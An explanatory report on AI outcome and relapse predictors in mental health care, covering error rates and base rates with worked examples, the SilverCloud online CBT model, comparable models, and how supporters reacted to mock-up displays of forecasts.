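# AI prediction in mental health care: design with clinicians and patients, and the concerns patients raise

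## What these tools predict and how their errors are counted

AI prediction tools in mental health care are computer models that estimate whether the symptoms of a person in treatment will ease, whether an illness will return, or whether the person will come to harm. Developers train a model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then run it on current patients. When the estimate suggests that someone may need more help, the tool can alert staff, the patient or, in some designs, a relative.

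Some models use only the scores of questionnaires that patients already fill in as part of treatment. Others use health records, social media posts or data from phones. A phone can collect answers to short, regular questionnaires (active symptom monitoring), or it can record location, movement and sleep without the person entering anything (passive sensing). Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues report in *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health* that models for depression, anxiety and stress have mostly used phone sensors and social media text. They attribute this partly to the expense of collecting good clinical data. Researchers often use public datasets or recruit healthy volunteers instead, and most of the resulting papers show only that an algorithm performs well on the data used to develop it.

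### Online CBT and its two questionnaires

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change the habits of thought and behaviour that keep depression or anxiety going. Online CBT (iCBT) puts most of this teaching in an internet program that patients work through in their own time, often with a trained supporter. According to NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the English NHS, the supporter encourages the patient to complete the program, recommends extra material and reviews progress.

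In NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, this supporter is a Psychological Wellbeing Practitioner. The service uses stepped care, in which many people with milder problems start with the least intrusive treatment, such as online CBT, and staff move them up to full therapy with a therapist if they do not recover. On the platform that Thieme and colleagues studied, made by SilverCloud, the supporter reviews each patient every week or two. The supporter reads a dashboard of questionnaire scores, pages visited, exercises completed, logins and messages, then adapts a message template to the patient and sends it. Each review typically takes 10 to 15 minutes. Most supporters are psychology graduates with some further training. Many treat the job as a step towards another career, so a fair number are always new to it.

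The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression and gives a score from 0 to 27; the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety and runs from 0 to 21. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024), patients complete both at every session. A score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, counts as a clinical case. Because the same person can answer slightly differently from one day to the next, the manual sets a threshold for "reliable" change of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. Patients show reliable improvement if at least one score falls by that much and neither rises by that much. For example, a patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 9 has improved reliably, provided their anxiety has not reliably worsened. A fall from 11 to 9 also takes a patient below the clinical cut-off, but on that score alone the change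 could be day-to-day variation.

Services used to measure symptoms only at the start and end of treatment, so they had no final score for people who left early, who tended to have done worse. Services now measure symptoms at every session, so they nearly always have a final score, and NHS England has outcome data for about 98.5% of treated patients. These records give developers the long series of scores with known outcomes that they need to train a model. However, the GAD-7 does not cover compulsions, panic attacks or intrusive memories of a trauma, so the manual recommends a more specific scale for patients whose main problem is one of these. Supporters also told Thieme and colleagues that they read the scores alongside what patients write and say, because a score may not reflect what is going on in someone's life.

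*A pragmatic randomized waitlist-controlled effectiveness and cost-effectiveness trial of digital interventions* (Richards, Enrique and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 361 people in an NHS service to supported online CBT or an eight-week waiting list. Among those with results at eight weeks, 63.4% of the online CBT group had reliably improved, against 34.4% of the waiting list. SilverCloud employed some of the authors, and comparisons with a waiting list tend to give larger effects than comparisons with usual care. More than a third of treated patients had not reliably improved, and a predictor is meant to identify such patients early. About a third of the waiting list also improved, so a correct forecast of improvement is not evidence that the treatment caused it.

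### Psychosis, schizophrenia and relapse

Psychosis seriously disturbs a person's sense of what is real. They may hear voices that nobody else hears, or hold a fixed belief that the evidence plainly contradicts. Schizophrenia is one cause. WHO's *Schizophrenia* (2025) also lists jumbled thinking, very limited speech and social withdrawal as symptoms, and reports that the illness affects about 23 million people worldwide, or 1 in 345. Schizophrenia usually begins in late adolescence or the twenties. In at least a third of people the symptoms disappear completely, while for some others the illness comes and goes throughout life.

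A relapse is a return or marked worsening of symptoms after a better period. About half of people relapse within three years of a first episode of psychosis, according to *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (2026), an interview study from CONNECT, a British project developing a relapse predictor. People who relapse can lose a job or a place on a course, and often have to stay in hospital. Clinicians usually rely on what patients remember at infrequent appointments, so early signs are easy to miss, which is why there is interest in watching for them between appointments.

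Researchers have had no standard definition of relapse, though. Howes, Bukala and colleagues, in *Relapse in Schizophrenia*, reviewed randomised trials from 2012 to 2024 and found only two pairs of studies that used the same criteria. In 85% of the studies, a clinician's judgement alone was enough to establish a relapse. Older observational research relied heavily on hospital admission to identify relapse. Olivares, Sermon and colleagues (2013), in *Definitions and drivers of relapse in patients with schizophrenia*, found that 62% of the publications that defined relapse mentioned admission, many of them as a stand-in for relapse or as part of its definition. The team, most of whom worked for the drug company Janssen, described admission as a useful proxy.

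Hospital admission is a convenient outcome to predict because it leaves a record. But whether a person is admitted depends on free beds, local practice and whether anyone noticed in time, as well as on how ill the person is. If a model trained to predict admissions flags a man who then becomes very ill at home and recovers there, the study will count that flag as a mistake.

Howes and colleagues propose a stricter definition of relapse. A person must first have an episode of illness, followed by at least 12 weeks with symptoms no worse than moderate. Their symptoms must then worsen again to at least moderate severity, normally for a week or more. If researchers adopt this definition, relapse predictors will become easier to compare.

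### How much of the work the software does

A program that gives a supporter a forecast has a different role from one that treats the patient by itself. In *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*, Miner and colleagues (2019) describe four ways to divide the work between people and AI. They were writing about software that listens to therapy or talks with the patient, but their scheme is also useful for prediction.

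In "humans only" care, therapy stays as it is, and usually only the patient and the clinician hear what is said. In "human delivered, AI informed" care, a clinician still gives the treatment, while software picks out clinically relevant information, such as symptoms, and passes it to the clinician or the patient. In "AI delivered, human supervised" care, patients talk to the software, and a clinician either screens them first and gives the software particular tasks, or supervises the conversations. In "AI only" care, patients talk to the software without a clinician's supervision.

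Miner and colleagues expected access to care to improve only in the two arrangements where software delivers the treatment, because the number of patients treated then depends less on clinicians' hours. Supervision reduces that gain. They thought AI-informed care might improve quality but also disturb the relationship between clinician and patient, and in 2019 they listed the quality of AI-delivered care as "unknown".

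Most prediction tools count as human-delivered, AI-informed care, at least when a staff member reads the flag and decides what to do. An alert that goes straight to a patient's phone, or to their mother's, is harder to classify because no clinician has reviewed it and the software is not giving treatment.

### Designing with the people affected

Human-centred design means learning the needs and fears of the people who will use a tool or be assessed by it, and using them to decide what to build. It usually begins with interviews about how people work or live now. Designers then make mock-ups, which are non-working pictures of screens, and later prototypes, which partly work. At each stage they watch how people interpret the design, then revise it. A mock-up takes little work to replace, and it gets reactions that an abstract question would not. For example, people who accept the idea of "a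 prediction of the outcome" may be alarmed by a red dial next to a patient's name. For their online CBT predictor, Thieme and colleagues interviewed 15 supporters before choosing what to predict, then ran 13 design sessions with mock-ups.

Who takes part matters, and so does how early they join. Supporters can explain what would help them in a 15-minute review, but they cannot speak for patients about what it is like to be the subject of a forecast. More than 100 experts from 37 countries, including people who had lived through relapse, contributed to the relapse criteria of Howes and colleagues. But in The Mental Elf's *Consensus reached on the meaning of relapse in schizophrenia, or is it?*, Helene Speyer objects that patients and carers only got to review criteria that others had already drafted, and she calls their involvement tokenistic.

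Much of the evidence on patients' views of these tools comes from interviews, which are much better at showing the range of concerns and the reasons behind them than at showing how common each concern is. One person's account of why an alert to their family would frighten them can expose a flaw that no accuracy figure would reveal, whether or not most patients would agree.

Interviews cannot establish how common a view is. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* has a sample of 58, which is large for this kind of work, but the researchers chose participants for variety in age, ethnicity, region, type of service and experience with digital tools. This method is good for hearing many different concerns but not for estimating percentages. Everyone in the sample was in contact with services, spoke fluent English and was well enough to be interviewed,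 so people who want nothing to do with services or monitoring are probably missing. The questions were also hypothetical, because the algorithm was not yet finished. A survey of a representative sample is needed to measure how many patients share a worry, and only a trial can show whether they would keep the app switched on for a year.

### Right flags, false alarms and missed cases

A prediction tool can err by flagging someone who did not need help (a false alarm) or by missing a case. Four numbers measure how often these errors happen.

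Sensitivity is the share the tool flags of the people who turn out to need help. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged of the people who turn out not to need help. The base rate is how common the predicted event is in the group. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, which matters most to someone who has just been flagged.

In this report, a "positive" is a flag, meaning a prediction that the person may need more help. Some studies use the opposite labels. Thieme and colleagues, for instance, treat "will improve" as the positive result, so what they call specificity is sensitivity here, and vice versa. Figures from such studies have been converted to match this report's definition.

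The first three numbers determine the fourth:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a service uses a tool to monitor 1,000 people, 5% of them relapse in a given month, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

| | Relapse | No relapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No flag | 10 | 760 | 770 |
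| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 40 of the 50 relapses. It also wrongly flags a fifth of the 950 people who do not relapse, and because that group is so much larger, this produces 190 false alarms. Only 40 of the 230 flags, or about 17%, are correct. Overall accuracy, which papers often report first, is misleading here because the tool classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

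The flags are still informative, since a flagged person has a 17% chance of relapse that month, compared with about 1.3% for an unflagged person. Whether that is good enough depends on the response to a flag. A friendly phone call to 230 flagged people may be well justified if it reaches 40 of them before they relapse, but changing medication for all 230 would be hard to defend.

The low base rate is the main reason so many flags are wrong. If half of a group relapses over three years at a steady pace, fewer than 2% relapse in any one month. Even at 2%, the same tool would give 16 correct flags and 196 false alarms per 1,000 people, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be right. By contrast, in the online CBT trial by Richards and colleagues, about 37% of treated patients did not reliably improve. At that base rate, roughly 70% of the flags from an equally good tool would be right.

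Developers can trade one error for the other. Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. Suppose a stricter cut-off in the invented service raised specificity to 95% and lowered sensitivity to 50%. False alarms would fall from 190 to about 48, and about a third of flags would be right, but the tool would miss 25 relapses instead of 10. Which cut-off is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and to whom.

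Clinicians make the same two kinds of error when they predict risk themselves. NHS England warns that standard questions about suicide risk predict very poorly when used alone. Of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, clinicians had rated four out of five as "low risk" at their last contact. If any rating above "low" counts as a flag, these ratings had a sensitivity of about 20%. The manual advises clinicians to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, and to make a safety plan with every patient.

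## Predicting who will improve in online CBT: the choice of target and the model

SilverCloud's platform was a convenient place to introduce a predictor because supporters already reviewed the symptom scores it collected. In a three-year project, a team from Microsoft Research, SilverCloud Health and Trinity College Dublin worked out what AI could add. They began by asking supporters how they did their job.

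### What supporters look for in a 15-minute review

*Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters* (Thieme, 2020) gives the full account of these interviews. The 15 supporters all worked for one NHS organisation. Most rated themselves as experienced with SilverCloud and had at least 15 online patients, who made up about half of their caseload. In one-hour calls, they explained how they reviewed a patient and personalised their messages, and what information they lacked.

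Most supporters start a review by checking for danger. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and if the patient's answer is higher than before, the supporter sees a warning on the screen and often phones the patient. The supporter then looks at the trend in the scores. If they are falling gradually, the supporter spends little time on them. If they are flat, erratic or rising, the supporter looks for a barrier, for example by checking whether the patient keeps reporting bad sleep, or asks how things are going. Supporters bring the cases of patients who have not improved after several weeks to case management supervision, where they and other clinicians discuss whether to change the program or move the patient to more intensive care.

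The interviews suggested many uses for AI. A model might detect risk earlier, identify why a patient was not making progress, or warn that someone was about to stop logging in. Software might pick out the important lines in a long message or help new supporters with their writing. It might also estimate early on whether a patient was likely to benefit from the treatment.

The team could not pursue several of these ideas for privacy reasons. It removed free text, demographic details and dates from the records before analysing them, so it could not train a model on what patients had written. It did build one model of how patients engaged with the program, and another that suggested which module might be associated with the largest fall in symptoms at a given point in treatment.

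Supporters enjoyed unlocking new modules for patients because it gave them a sense of purpose, and an automatic choice of the "optimal" module could have made their contribution seem smaller. Thieme and colleagues add that even professionals struggle to work out the best treatment for a particular person, so a specific recommendation is hard to get right. A wrong one could put patients off the treatment. The team's clinical collaborators argued for predicting outcomes instead of recommending modules.

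Supporters were less sure. Thieme asked only four of the 15 how they would feel about an automatic forecast. Three saw value in catching problems sooner, but one of them also called the idea a "double-edged sword", because colleagues who expected a patient to do badly might not put much effort in. The fourth did not believe that anyone could realistically predict a patient's progress. The interviews showed that supporters wanted to know sooner who was struggling, but the decision to forecast outcomes was based at least as much on the available data and the clinical literature, and no patients took part in that decision.

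The team chose to predict reliable improvement, which NHS services already use to judge treatment. Their technical paper, *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023), explains that a yes-or-no threshold gives a clearer warning than a predicted score. But a patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 15 gets the same label as one whose score rises from 12 to 18, so a flag from this tool does not mean that the patient is getting worse. Thieme and colleagues accept that the threshold may be too high, since a smaller improvement then looks like a failure.

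### Feedback-informed therapy

The clinical reason for forecasting came from feedback-informed therapy, in which therapists regularly receive information about a patient's progress and adjust the treatment if it does not seem to be working. In a common version, software draws an expected curve for the patient based on how past patients with similar starting scores progressed. If the patient falls too far behind the curve, the therapist receives a "not on track" warning.

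Therapists may need such warnings because they often overestimate their own patients' chances of a good outcome, according to research cited in *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom change during psychological therapy*. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which feedback halved the rate of deterioration among patients who were not on track. In one study, the change in symptoms by the third session accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes.

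More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with 79 therapists in routine UK care, in which feedback produced small improvements, mainly for patients who were not on track. They also cite a meta-analysis in which about 40% of the effects from randomised trials were null or negative, before any correction for unpublished results. Few studies have tested feedback in online CBT, where the supporter may be able to act on a warning only through a short written message every week or two. A forecast can help only if the supporter has something different to offer, such as extra sessions, another program or face-to-face therapy.

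### From a row of scores to a forecast

The team used the records of 46,313 patients who had enrolled in SilverCloud's depression and anxiety program between January 2015 and March 2019, had a supporter, and had completed one of the questionnaires at least twice. (The technical paper gives the total as 45,876.) The team trained two models on these records, one for the PHQ-9 and one for the GAD-7. Both are recurrent neural networks, which are designed for sequential data.

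Suppose a patient's first three PHQ-9 scores are 16, 14 and 11. The network processes them one at a time, updating a 50-number summary of the sequence after each score. Adjustable "gates" control how much of the old summary carries over, so a large early fall can still affect the result weeks later. After the third score, a final layer converts the summary into a probability that the patient will have reliably improved by the end of treatment. If the probability is below a chosen cut-off, the patient gets a flag. The calculation runs again after each new questionnaire.

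Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to bring its forecasts for past patients closer to their known outcomes. The team trained the network on a random 70% of patients, compared different versions of it on another 20%, and kept the last 10% for a final test. The team defined the end of treatment as the eighth review, which came after about 13 weeks on average. For patients who left earlier, it used their last score as the outcome.

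Other data improved the predictions very little. The team had counts of 1,133 kinds of activity on the platform, such as viewing a particular page or using a particular exercise. Adding these to the scores raised accuracy from 83.75% to 83.9% for depression and from 78.9% to 79.9% for anxiety. With activity counts alone, accuracy was 71% and 61%, about the same as predicting "no improvement" for everyone. Prasad and colleagues suggest that any benefit from using the program already appears in the previous weeks' scores. They also point out that page views are a poor measure of how attentively patients read. Using the answers to individual questions instead of the totals did not help either, so the final models need only one number per review.

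### What 87% accuracy means for 1,000 patients

Forecasts made with at least three questionnaires were 87.77% accurate on the PHQ-9 and 87.37% accurate on the GAD-7. When the labels of Thieme and colleagues are converted so that non-improvement is the positive class, both models have a sensitivity of 95%, so they flag 95 of every 100 patients who do not improve. Their specificity is 66.1% for depression and 70.27% for anxiety, so they wrongly flag about a third of the patients who do improve.

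The three depression figures are consistent with one another if about 25% of patients improve. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

| | Do not improve | Improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 712 | 85 | 797 |
| No flag | 38 | 165 | 203 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 89% of the time when it flags a patient as unlikely to improve (712 of 797) and about 81% of the time when it predicts improvement (165 of 203). Always guessing "no improvement" would be right for 75% of patients, which means 250 mistakes per 1,000. The model makes 123, about half as many.

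The base rate of 25% is an inference, but it is close to the figure in the technical paper, where Prasad and colleagues report that about 26% of patients reliably improved on the PHQ-9. For the GAD-7, the same calculation gives 31%, while they report 38%. The mismatch probably arises because the accuracy and 95% sensitivity figures come from different cut-offs. Patients who stay long enough to complete three questionnaires may also improve more often than those who leave sooner. The example does not depend much on the exact rate. If the true rate for depression were 30%, a flag would be right 87% of the time and a forecast of improvement 85% of the time.

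Both rates are lower than the 63% who reliably improved in the trial by Richards and colleagues, partly because the NHS definition counts a large enough fall in score on either questionnaire as improvement, whereas each model covers only one. The SilverCloud records also include people who left after two questionnaires and people whose symptoms were mild from the start.

Including patients with mild symptoms inflates the model's accuracy. A PHQ-9 score of 5 cannot fall by 6 points, so the result for a patient who starts with that score is certain in advance. Accuracy was 94% for patients who started with mild depression, 86% for moderate and 84% for severe.

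A more serious problem is that when patients left early, the model already had their last score, which determined the outcome, when it made its final forecast. The 87% figure combines forecasts made after the third questionnaire with all the later ones, including each patient's last. If a patient stopped after four questionnaires, for example, the fourth forecast used the score that decided the outcome. Some of the 87% therefore reflects improvement that had already happened. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their handling of patients who left early could distort the results, and they separately checked the results for patients who had completed all eight questionnaires.

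Waiting for three questionnaires also leaves most patients without a forecast. Collecting them typically takes up to six weeks, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that almost 60% of patients would drop out, change program or finish before then. The patients left out would include those at risk of dropping out in the first two or three weeks, who might benefit most from a warning.

The models were similarly accurate on new patients and on the original data. In three outside datasets, one of them American, accuracy across all stages of treatment was 82% to 86% for depression and 77% to 78% for anxiety. There is much less evidence on whether the models work equally well for different groups of people. The team had details of age, gender and ethnicity for only one outside dataset, of 82 patients, which is far too few to rule out important differences.

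### Which mistake is worse

The team chose a cut-off that misses few patients who will not improve, although it produces more false alarms. Its clinicians considered missing such a patient the worse mistake, because someone who needed extra help might not get it. After a false alarm, they expected supporters to work harder to understand the patient's difficulties, and the patient to improve anyway. They recognised that false alarms could still waste staff time or move someone into more intensive care than they needed.

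The technical paper gives the error rates at several cut-offs, which can be used to test this reasoning. The table below applies the depression model's rates to 1,000 patients, 26% of whom improve. It shows more false alarms than the earlier example because these rates cover forecasts at every stage of treatment.

| Share of non-improvers flagged | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74 | 99 |
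| 95% | 37 | 122 |
| 97% | 22 | 128 |

For the depression model, going from 90% to 95% prevents 37 missed cases and adds 23 false alarms, which would be worthwhile even if the two mistakes were equally bad. Going to 97% would prevent another 15 missed cases and add only six more false alarms, so if missed cases are worse, the team could have been even stricter. For the anxiety model, going from 95% to 97% would prevent about 12 missed cases but add 25 false alarms.

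This calculation treats each false alarm as a separate, fairly small burden, but the burden adds up when a supporter has to respond to every flag. In the 1,000-patient example, the tool flags about 80% of patients. A supporter with 30 online patients would have 24 flags, and spending ten extra minutes on each would take four hours per round of reviews. With most patients flagged, the supporter would also learn little about whom to call first. Hisler and colleagues report that in the later trial, which left out patients with low starting scores, the first forecast still flagged about 62% of eligible patients.

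The clinicians also assumed that a flag would lead to more effort. The supporter who called prediction a double-edged sword feared it would lead to less. If so, a false alarm could harm a patient who was going to get better. Supporters in the trial mostly said they looked more closely at flagged patients and gave patients with good forecasts the same support as before. If their accounts are accurate, a patient the model fails to flag misses some extra attention but still gets the usual care.

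### What the scores leave out

The models' mistakes typically involve sudden changes in symptoms. The models are likely to flag a patient who scores 16, 15 and 15, even if the score later drops to 8, and to forecast improvement for one who scores 16, 9 and 8, even if the symptoms then return. Many errors also involve patients who finish so close to the threshold that a point or two decides whether they count as improved.

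Supporters sometimes have information that would help with such cases but is missing from a forecast based on total scores. One told Thieme that she would not worry much about a high anxiety score if the patient had not yet reached the module on worry. Others mentioned students with exams coming up, and teachers whose mood dropped in the holidays when they lost the structure of term.

Scores can also understate a problem. One supporter described a patient who usually logged in regularly but one week logged in once, looked at a single page and left no comment. The patient's PHQ-9 total had risen only modestly, but the answer to the ninth question, about suicidal thoughts, had also changed. The supporter called and learned that the patient was really struggling and that the suicidal thoughts had become more frequent and intense. A model that receives only the total would have registered a small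 rise, so the forecast cannot replace the separate check on the ninth question.

The clinician can also affect the outcome. *Predicting treatment success and failure using routine outcome data* (2025) found that a patient's chances of success, failure or leaving early varied significantly with the clinician. The clinician may matter less in online CBT, where patients learn mostly from the program. In the SilverCloud trial, differences between supporters accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

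Even a correct flag does not show why the patient is not improving or what to do about it. The team deliberately left those judgments to the supporter, partly because a wrong explanation could do more harm than a wrong forecast.

### Simpler models and newer ones

A neural network may not be necessary for this task. *Dynamic prediction of psychological treatment outcomes* (Bone, Simmonds-Buckley and Thwaites, 2021) describes Oracle, a predictor for NHS talking therapy that also updates its forecast as new scores come in. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and converts the sum into a probability. Oracle's target is stricter than SilverCloud's because the improvement in symptoms must be clinically significant as well as reliable.

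Oracle's developers trained the first version on data from 2,317 patients in Leeds and tested it on data from 2,036 patients in another NHS trust. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who improved than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Oracle's AUC was only 0.59 at the first session but reached 0.81 by the seventh.

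The team then retrained Oracle on 42,992 patients from four trusts and tested it on 30,026 from four others. Its average AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the older expected-curve method. It performed about as well as five machine learning models, including a neural network. Even a version that used only the starting and current scores did about as well as the more complex models.

SilverCloud's models had higher AUCs, 0.895 for depression and 0.910 for anxiety, with three or more questionnaires. But the two projects had different patients and targets, and SilverCloud's figures include forecasts for people whose final score was already among the model's inputs. On SilverCloud's data, the network beat logistic regression, but so did a simple formula that follows the trend in the scores. The network was consistently better than that formula only when it had three or more scores.

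Researchers in Stockholm have since tested whether messages between patients and therapists improve the predictions. In *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes*, Hentati Isacsson, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues (2025) used records from the first four weeks of treatment to try to predict symptoms after 12 weeks. The records came from 6,613 patients who had online CBT for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is not raised by always predicting the more common outcome.

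A simple regression on the symptom scores did best, with a balanced accuracy of 70% (95% confidence interval 60% to 81%). The best model that used only the messages reached 60%, and combining messages with scores gave 68%. This was a harder test than SilverCloud's because every forecast came weeks before the outcome.

Despite this result, the messages may still contain useful information. The best text model used BERT, a type of language model from 2018 that can process only about 510 words or word fragments at a time. Patients and therapists had exchanged more than 3,000 words on average, so the researchers had to cut most of the text. They did not test newer generative models.

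The Stockholm group has also trained a predictor on symptom scores, messages, homework and background information combined. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (2025) describes the group's plan to test a decision support tool of this kind without telling patients, therapists or assessors who is in which trial arm. The researchers knew of no earlier trial of such feedback that had blinded all three.

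## Showing the prediction to supporters: design sessions and the final screen

Once the SilverCloud models worked, the team had to decide what a supporter should see. Depending on the screen design, a supporter can read the same probability as a warning about a patient or as criticism of their own work. Thieme and colleagues therefore tried several designs with supporters before SilverCloud built anything.

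### Five mock-ups

Over six weeks, the researchers and SilverCloud's designers sketched many ways of showing a forecast and picked five clearly different ones. Four appeared on the patient's page, next to the curves of past symptom scores, and the fifth appeared in the list of all the supporter's patients.

| Mock-up | What supporters saw | What the team wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A dial running from a red "no" to a green "yes", with a needle and a percentage for the model's certainty | Whether a bold picture makes a yes-or-no forecast easy to grasp |
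| Table of outcomes | Labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for reliable improvement and other outcomes, such as deterioration | Whether words are enough, and whether supporters want several outcomes at once |
| Visual cue with text | A small bar with zones for "no", "uncertain" and "yes", an arrow and a short label | Whether a simple picture makes the label clearer without a potentially misleading number |
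| Comparison | Progress bars and percentages, with an option to compare the patient with others who had similar scores | Whether comparison helps supporters interpret a forecast |
| Dashboard | Percentages for every patient on the supporter's list | Whether an overview is useful at the start of a review |

The 13 supporters all worked for Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust. Seven had also taken part in the earlier interviews, so the project involved 21 supporters in all. Four of the 13 had leadership or service improvement roles. None was a trainee, and only one rated their experience with SilverCloud below "intermediate".

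Each supporter had a one-hour video call with Thieme, who explained what the model predicted and said it was 87% accurate. Thieme then asked how they might use such a prediction, showed them the mock-ups and discussed their concerns.

Supporters liked the small visual cue best. They found it neutral and quick to read, although some thought the graphic was too small and wanted percentages as well. Many also liked the wheel because they could take it in almost instantly, but one found its red "no" "attacking", like a warning light in a car. Supporters could also misread the left side of the wheel as "getting worse", which the model does not predict.

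The table of outcomes was less popular. Most supporters found its labels vague and struggled to tell "likely" from "very likely". A few saw some use in the extra outcomes, which they already discuss with managers and when discharging patients.

All the supporters found the comparison too detailed and complicated. But some thought data on similar patients made the forecast more believable, and one said it felt "a bit more solid" because it came from people who had used the program. Another objected that treatment was hard enough to personalise without measuring each patient against everyone else.

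The dashboard was easy to read, and the team coloured every percentage green, even the low ones, to avoid discouraging supporters. But supporters mostly use the dashboard to open a patient's record. It also showed patients at different stages of treatment side by side, which makes their forecasts hard to compare.

Some supporters wanted a percentage because the words were ambiguous, while one expected to get "too hung up" on the difference between 95% and 98%. Supporters gave their preferences in the sessions but were not tested on how accurately they read each design. The designs might have ranked differently in such a test, since the popular wheel was also easy to misread.

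### How supporters expected to use a forecast

Supporters expected a good forecast to reassure them that the treatment was working and they could carry on, and a bad one to prompt them to find out what was wrong. One said they had relied on what online patients chose to write, whereas an early warning would give them a reason to phone. If the forecast was bad, others would break the material into smaller pieces, tailor it more closely to the patient or review progress more often.

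Supporters also saw a use for forecasts in case management supervision. A supporter who already suspected that online CBT was not helping could use a bad forecast to support moving the patient to more intensive care. One said that a colleague might complete six sessions with a patient before changing the treatment, and that a forecast at the third session could bring the decision forward. But supporters also said a bad forecast might show that someone needed more than the usual four to six reviews, so the same forecast could lead one supporter to extend the treatment and another to end it.

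Some team leads and supervisors wanted to use the forecasts to monitor staff. One said their only information about a supporter's work came from complaints and from recovery rates, which often arrive at the end of treatment. If several of a supporter's patients had bad forecasts, this person would have a "gentle conversation" about whether the supporter needed help. A few supporters thought senior managers could use the forecasts to see whether the service would meet its targets or needed more staff.

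However, the forecasts are poorly suited to judging individual supporters. Patients' scores in the SilverCloud trial hardly varied between supporters, so a run of bad forecasts would probably reflect which patients a supporter was assigned. A manager could still use the forecasts to see who has a difficult caseload.

### Discouragement, over-reliance and wrong forecasts

Most of the supporters worried that bad forecasts would hurt their confidence. One said they might take a forecast as a "personal question mark over your competencies". Another imagined working hard with a patient, seeing the same bad forecast again and wondering, "Is this me?" This supporter could also imagine giving up after three sessions and waiting to take the case to supervision. Others expected to treat a bad forecast as a challenge, or to attribute it to the patient's circumstances or the limits of the data.

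Supporters thought their reaction would depend partly on how stressed they were and how many bad forecasts they saw. One said that seeing a list of patients with poor chances at every login would be demotivating and might affect how they approached those patients. This worry is realistic because the depression model flags most patients at the cut-off the team chose. Supporters also feared that comparing patients would encourage them to compete with each other, in a service that already emphasises statistics.

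Supporters were also concerned about over-reliance, or accepting a forecast without weighing it against what else they know about the patient. One said that the pace of work left little time to reflect and that therapists could easily be drawn into "shortcuts". Another said they would usually trust an accurate prediction "more than my own intuition", unless they had a really good reason not to. That policy is defensible, since therapists tend to be too optimistic about their own patients, but a supporter may not have time to find out whether there is a good reason to disagree.

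New supporters are probably most at risk of relying too much on the forecast, because they have less experience to check it against. The sample included no trainees, so most of the evidence about new supporters came from more experienced colleagues imagining how new supporters would behave. Most participants said they themselves would treat the forecast as one piece of information among several.

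A forecast of improvement could also do harm. A few supporters thought they might offer lighter "check-ins" to patients who were expected to improve, which would leave more time for the others. One feared that therapists would "quickly push them through the treatment" without making sure the improvement would last. In the earlier example, about one in five forecasts of improvement was wrong, so supporters who cut back their help because of such a forecast will sometimes do so for patients who need more.

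Supporters were generally fairly relaxed about wrong forecasts. They expected to keep monitoring every patient, so they thought most errors would have little effect. One reasoned that clinicians already make mistakes and that a tool would be worthwhile if it raised the overall recovery rate, even though it would be wrong about one patient in ten. Another was less comfortable with moving a patient back and forth between treatments "for no reason really". Supporters also mentioned that errors could lead to unnecessary sessions and burnout, or give a false picture of the service's recovery rate and so affect its funding. They said they would start to ignore the tool if it was often wrong.

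A single accuracy figure may have made it harder for supporters to judge these risks. "One in ten" is about right for how often forecasts of a bad outcome are wrong, but it understates the error rate for forecasts of a good outcome.

The supporters had volunteered for a study of new technology, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the group more favourable to it than most. The supporters were also predicting how they would behave, and only a trial could show whether they were right.

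### The final screen

SilverCloud's designers based the final screen on the small visual cue. For each questionnaire, the screen shows a row of five boxes running from grey to green, with a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for the patient's chance of reliable improvement. The designers used grey instead of red so that a bad forecast would not look like an alarm. They put the percentages in a drop-down menu so that supporters could choose whether to see them.

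The review status area at the top of the patient's page shows the forecast, how active the patient has been, and whether a review is due. The same page shows the curves of past PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, so supporters can compare the forecast with the scores it came from and with everything else they know about the patient. Putting the forecast on this page also keeps attention on one patient at a time. The designers left out the comparison with similar patients and the dashboard columns, which supporters had associated with competition and pressure.

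Some patients get no forecast. The model needs three completed questionnaires before the team considers it accurate enough. The team also decided against showing a forecast to supporters when the patient's starting score was too low for reliable improvement, and set the limits at 6 on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. (Someone who starts at exactly 6 could in theory fall to 0, but only by losing every symptom.)

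The team also excluded patients who start below the clinical cut-offs. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 8 would have to reach 2 or lower to improve reliably, so the model would nearly always predict no reliable improvement. A supporter might then think the patient was doing badly, although the score was already in the range the NHS counts as recovered.

The designers considered attaching a note to the cases of patients with mild symptoms, explaining that the best result for them is to stay well. They put this in the general explanation of the tool instead, because they did not want supporters to ignore forecasts for everyone except the most severely ill, or to feel that the software was interpreting the patient for them. The researchers also wanted to see whether supporters would find unplanned uses for the forecast.

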